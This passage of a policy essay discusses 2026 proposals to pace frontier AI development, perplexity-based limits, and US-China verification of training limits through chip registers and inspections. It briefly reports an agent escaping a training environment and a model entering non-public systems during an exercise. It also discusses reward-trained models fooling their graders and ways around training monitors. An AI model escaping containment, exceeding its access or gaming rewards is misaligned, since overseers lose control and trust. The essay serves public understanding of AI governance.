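2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
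3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Embedding would help with short testing windows, but evaluators would still depend on the company's goodwill unless a law required it to admit them.

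The second step may conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train more slowly, a court might treat them as a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could solve this by exempting narrow safety agreements or by setting the limits itself, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement. Having Congress set the limits seems better, since an exemption would leave the companies to decide how fast to compete.

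That is close to the main complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that froze the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. This is a strong reason for someone other than Anthropic to set and check the conditions, though it doesn't make Amodei's account of the danger wrong.

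Delay also harms people outside the industry. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would mean many more deaths. Pacing wouldn't stop researchers from using existing models, however, and some of the delay in medicine has other causes. Axios reported that Amodei suggested reforms in June that would let agencies like the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster. Governments could therefore recover some of the lost time without speeding up AI development, though nobody knows how much.

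### Five principles in November

On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an analyst's newsletter, explains what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not just when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
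2. **Testing and auditing.** The government, or testers it licenses, must test models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** These work as in the September plan.
4. **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
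5. **Pacing.** If a model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, the company may not continue training it or may not deploy it.

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace development: limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or setting thresholds like those in the fifth principle. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A threshold lets a company move on as soon as it solves its safety problems, while a cap on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally.

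Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. They go further than the FRONTIER Act, which allows a suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. That is sensible after the improvised ban on Fable 5 in June.

He also opposes most federal pre-emption of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that obeyed the law could still be sued if it failed to take reasonable care. Both positions give companies a reason to do more than the federal minimum, but they also make the rules harder to predict.

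The speed limit is the newest idea and the least like a safety condition, because the wait ends on schedule whatever anyone finds. Its effect depends on how often a company finishes a new frontier model. If that happens every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of capabilities research for 12% of the time before its successor is ready, a 60-day wait for 50%, and a 90-day wait for 75%. These figures overstate the loss of speed, because the company's older models can keep doing research during the wait. The wait is still useful, because safety and security researchers can work with the best model before it starts improving the next one.

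### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. Amodei says this delay of six weeks or more is for improving security and alignment, and that no incident caused it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

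Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The pause in releases comes closest to a safety-led timeline because its end depends on a safeguard rather than a date, but Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. An embedded evaluator with a published target could fix that fairly easily.

Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below their initial price the week before.

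Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps, a process he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but argues that Anthropic's larger strategy, staying at the front so that others will follow its example, also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Amodei admits the tension, and adds in a footnote that a company can still lead on safety to some extent without being ahead in capabilities, which weakens the case for staying in front.

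### OpenAI's limit

Hours after Amodei's essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and the company says stopping came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports.

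Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average over a test text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and

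perplexity = e^(average loss).

A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

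Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a computing limit gets looser every year. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a reaction collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

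Comparing models from different companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

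The larger problem is that pretraining is only half of how companies make models capable. They follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. This second stage matters so much that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI's pretraining has improved a lot since then, so a limit would restrict more now.

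Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. If the limit applied only to American companies, a slowdown that large would use up a seven-month lead over China in about 15 months.

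### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a loss limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

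A company near the limit could game it by leaving out training text that resembles the test, which would worsen the model's score. It could then teach the missing skills through reinforcement learning. A limit meant to preserve control could therefore encourage a shift to reinforcement learning, which might itself be harmful because models trained for rewards sometimes learn to fool the person or system that grants them.

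Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested other measures: how much AI research is performed by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer to what Amodei and Kaplan fear most, AI that improves itself without human oversight. But a company has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as research "performed by AI", so these figures need an outside check even more than perplexity does.

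Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would probably work better as a trigger for further testing than as a limit. A sharp improvement in a model's score could require the company to run slower, more specific tests, and the results would determine whether it could continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which makes it hard to choose the right safeguard for a given score.

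| Rule | Trigger | Condition | Who checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, October 2020 | Request for emergency authorisation | Median of two months' follow-up | FDA | No authorisation |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Model reaches a capability threshold | Matching safety and security | A qualified agency | No further training or no deployment |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other measures | Proof of adequate safeguards, starting with monitoring | Not named | Not named |
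| Anthropic's pause in releases | New frontier model | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic | No general release |

OpenAI's proposal has the most gaps. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, since companies could fill the gaps later and OpenAI did publish figures that help its competitors. But the proposal can't delay anything until someone sets a number and checks it. The November proposal also gives governments no role, although Pachocki had said in September that AI companies couldn't deal with the risks alone and needed to cooperate with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

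### The geopolitical limit that remains

Amodei's plan still contains a geopolitical deadline. In Part 2 he rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he had promised that pacing would preserve the American lead. In effect, his plan lets the United States slow down for safety only while it stays ahead.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, mainly through tighter export controls.

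The two aims could still conflict. Suppose an agency blocks an American training run because nobody can monitor the model, and a Chinese company is three months behind. Under the safety condition, the agency would wait as long as necessary, but the geopolitical limit would end the wait after three months even if monitoring hadn't improved. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic could fall well short of that belief and still lack ordinary confidence in safety. Altman and Brockman make a stronger promise on paper. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they make no exception for China, though they also write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

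A rule that blocks training until a safety problem is solved conflicts with staying ahead of China whenever the problem takes longer to solve than the US lead lasts, unless Chinese developers accept a similar condition. A rule that blocks only public release rarely creates this conflict.

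## Slowing down together with China

If China accepted the same limits as the United States, American safety work would no longer have to be finished before China caught up. With a seven-month lead, the United States would fall about five months behind if it stopped alone for a year, but would keep its lead if China stopped too. Faster testing and tighter chip controls make the deadline easier to meet, while an agreement would remove it for as long as both sides kept to it.

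By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to slow anything down.

### What an agreement would need

Both governments would first have to prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) pointed out that AI out of human control, or in the hands of terrorists, would threaten both countries. But the analysts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, and a government that thinks it unlikely has little reason to slow down.

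The two sides would also need a limit they could both measure. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to measure but loosens over time. A limit on what models can do would track the danger more closely, but each country would have to let the other test its best unreleased models.

The United States and China would need a way to detect cheating, though it wouldn't have to be instant. If China secretly carried on at full speed and inspectors noticed after three months, the American lead would fall from seven months to four. If China could hide only enough chips to work at a fifth of its normal speed, three months of cheating would gain it about 0.6 months. China has no lead to protect it, so it might want stricter inspections than the United States does. Both would want them stricter still if AI were speeding up AI research, because each month of cheating would then produce more progress.

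Finally, each side would need a way to respond if the other cheated. The most believable response is to resume training, since a government can do that without anyone else's permission. It could also cut off trade in chips or in the minerals used to make them.

### Two accounts of one summit

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington in September had a more definite outcome, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's account of it.

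| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

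The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. On 26 September, China's Foreign Ministry told reporters only that it respected the American wording. The lack of a definition of an incident is a more serious problem than the disagreement over the name, which is mostly harmless.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the warning channel, what they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. American officials so far have no published guidance on whether to tell Beijing about a case like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts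 of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

A second case involves a factual error. Wang Zhiyuan's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts a CNN report about American special forces in the spring of 2026. An AI chatbot had helped produce an analysis containing the false claim that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst found the claim was baseless. Wang suggests the scare led to the incident channel, because negotiators met two days after CNN's story. But neither government has made that connection, and Bessent had been talking about an AI safety protocol since May.

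Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the summit he had again put the American lead ahead of new guardrails. His rejection is technically consistent with the summit's results, since two countries can warn each other of accidents without slowing the AI race between them. But it suggests that Trump saw the dialogue as a way to make the race less dangerous, not slower. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

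### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held the session due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or any results from one.

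The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel, or the broader agreement on AI safety reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

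Bessent described a more specific result the next day, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even the broader version governs how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Bessent's plans for the dialogue also contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

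### Counting chips

A limit on training is easier to check if it caps computing power, because large training runs need a lot of equipment. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act is 10²⁶ calculations. A chip like Nvidia's H100, working at 40% of its theoretical maximum, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so a run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. It would use roughly as much electricity as 35,000 American homes. If inspectors could account for all but 5,000 of a country's chips, a hidden run on those 5,000 would take 19 months.

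Inspectors could keep a register to track each chip from the factory to a data centre. No international register exists yet, but tracking would be easier because very few factories can make advanced AI chips. Companies already record their sales and governments record export licences, though the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows how incomplete these records can be. China would also have to let inspectors see the records of its own chipmakers, including Huawei.

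Software that reports a chip's location could help keep the register accurate, but China distrusts American tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American politicians had proposed compulsory tracking. A joint system would probably need hardware that both countries could take apart and examine. Even a perfect register would not show what the chips were being used for.

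### Inspecting data centres

Satellite photographs can reveal a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could check how many chips there are, how they are connected and how much power they use.

One precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory in each other's country. Anthropic cited the treaty in June 2026 when it called for a way to slow or pause AI development, though it accepted that AI would be harder to verify. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that it would be much harder, because missiles need silos and other large facilities, whereas companies can train AI covertly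 in private data centres.

This is only partly right, since a frontier data centre is also a large facility, but the work inside is easy to hide. No country lets foreign inspectors into its AI data centres, and companies would worry that the inspectors might steal their methods. Military sites would be even harder to inspect. The Fudan scholars point out that in May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. Inspectors would also need access to other countries, because Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia.

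### Monitoring training runs

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been doing without revealing a whole model:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and repeat short pieces of the training to see whether the record matches the fingerprints.

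The inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a forbidden run used 1% of the chips, 299 random checks would give them a 95% chance of catching it.

Researchers have worked on parts of such a system, but no government relies on one for frontier models. According to the Fudan scholars, in June 2026 there were no common standards for verification and no independent body to carry it out.

The method would also miss some important kinds of progress. Reinforcement learning can be spread over many groups of chips, and much of it looks like ordinary use of a model. A cheater could use chips that aren't on the register, steal a finished model, or discover a better training method in small experiments. Inspectors with all three kinds of access could probably catch a secret run on tens of thousands of chips, but they would have much more trouble catching a secret improvement in methods. AI systems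 that do research could speed up such improvements.

The Fudan scholars add that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups develop AI, so no pause could cover everyone. But few of them have enough chips to train a frontier model. An agreement could begin with the largest developers and extend to others as training became cheaper. The scholars' stronger objection is that AI could go through several generations while diplomats negotiated.

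### What each side suspects

American officials worry that China would keep going in secret while American companies stopped. Bessent has said that China won't pause, and Aschenbrenner expected each side to break any treaty. Chip smuggling and accusations that Chinese companies copied American models make it harder for Americans to trust a promise from China. Bessent also argued in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American labs to keep their lead. On that view, even an agreement that China honoured could be bad if it let China catch up.

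Many Chinese experts suspect that a slowdown is a way to hold China back. The Fudan scholars note that Anthropic published its June proposal three days after it filed to go public, and released new models five days after that. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations. American chip policy strengthens the suspicion. Washington tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the US trade representative had said in September that they weren't up for discussion.

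Beijing also wants a say in the rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards." His ministry wants the United Nations to play the central role, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out. When the United States signed an AI declaration with nine other countries in November, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" small circles.

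Better inspections could reduce the fear of cheating, but they wouldn't settle who gains from the terms. Stopping both countries on the same day would freeze the American lead, which China objects to. If they agreed on a common ceiling instead, American companies would reach it first and wait, and Chinese companies would catch up about seven months later. That seems fairer to China, but it would break Amodei's promise that pacing would preserve the American lead, so the United States would have to decide whether it wanted safety more than staying ahead.

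### Small steps, or an accident first

Some people on both sides think small steps can build towards a limit. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet of China's state broadcaster, calls these steps "low-hanging fruit" in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, told the outlet that an incident channel and measures against misuse are in China's interest. The commentary says the two governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk, since Americans tend to ask about catastrophe and Chinese officials about harm from everyday use. It says they should then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to do so.

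In the EconoTimes article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. These steps wouldn't slow either country down, which makes them easier to accept but also means they wouldn't ease the deadline pressure. They would still help with a later slowdown, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous models until both governments agree on what a dangerous model is.

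Pessimists can reply that governments accept even modest restraints only after a serious scare. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They didn't agree to station inspectors at each other's missile factories until 1987. The AI break-ins of 2026 were much less frightening than the missile crisis and led to no binding limit on training in either country. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that because both governments value AI for global competition, it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

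The September agreement counts against the strongest form of this pessimism, because the two governments accepted an incident channel without a disaster prompting them to. But they haven't shown that the channel works, and the pessimists may well be right about limits on training.

Waiting for an accident would also be risky, because an accident might not bring the two sides together. If an American model escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading while the two countries haven't agreed when to notify each other or how to respond. They could agree on a list of reportable incidents without reducing anyone's lead.
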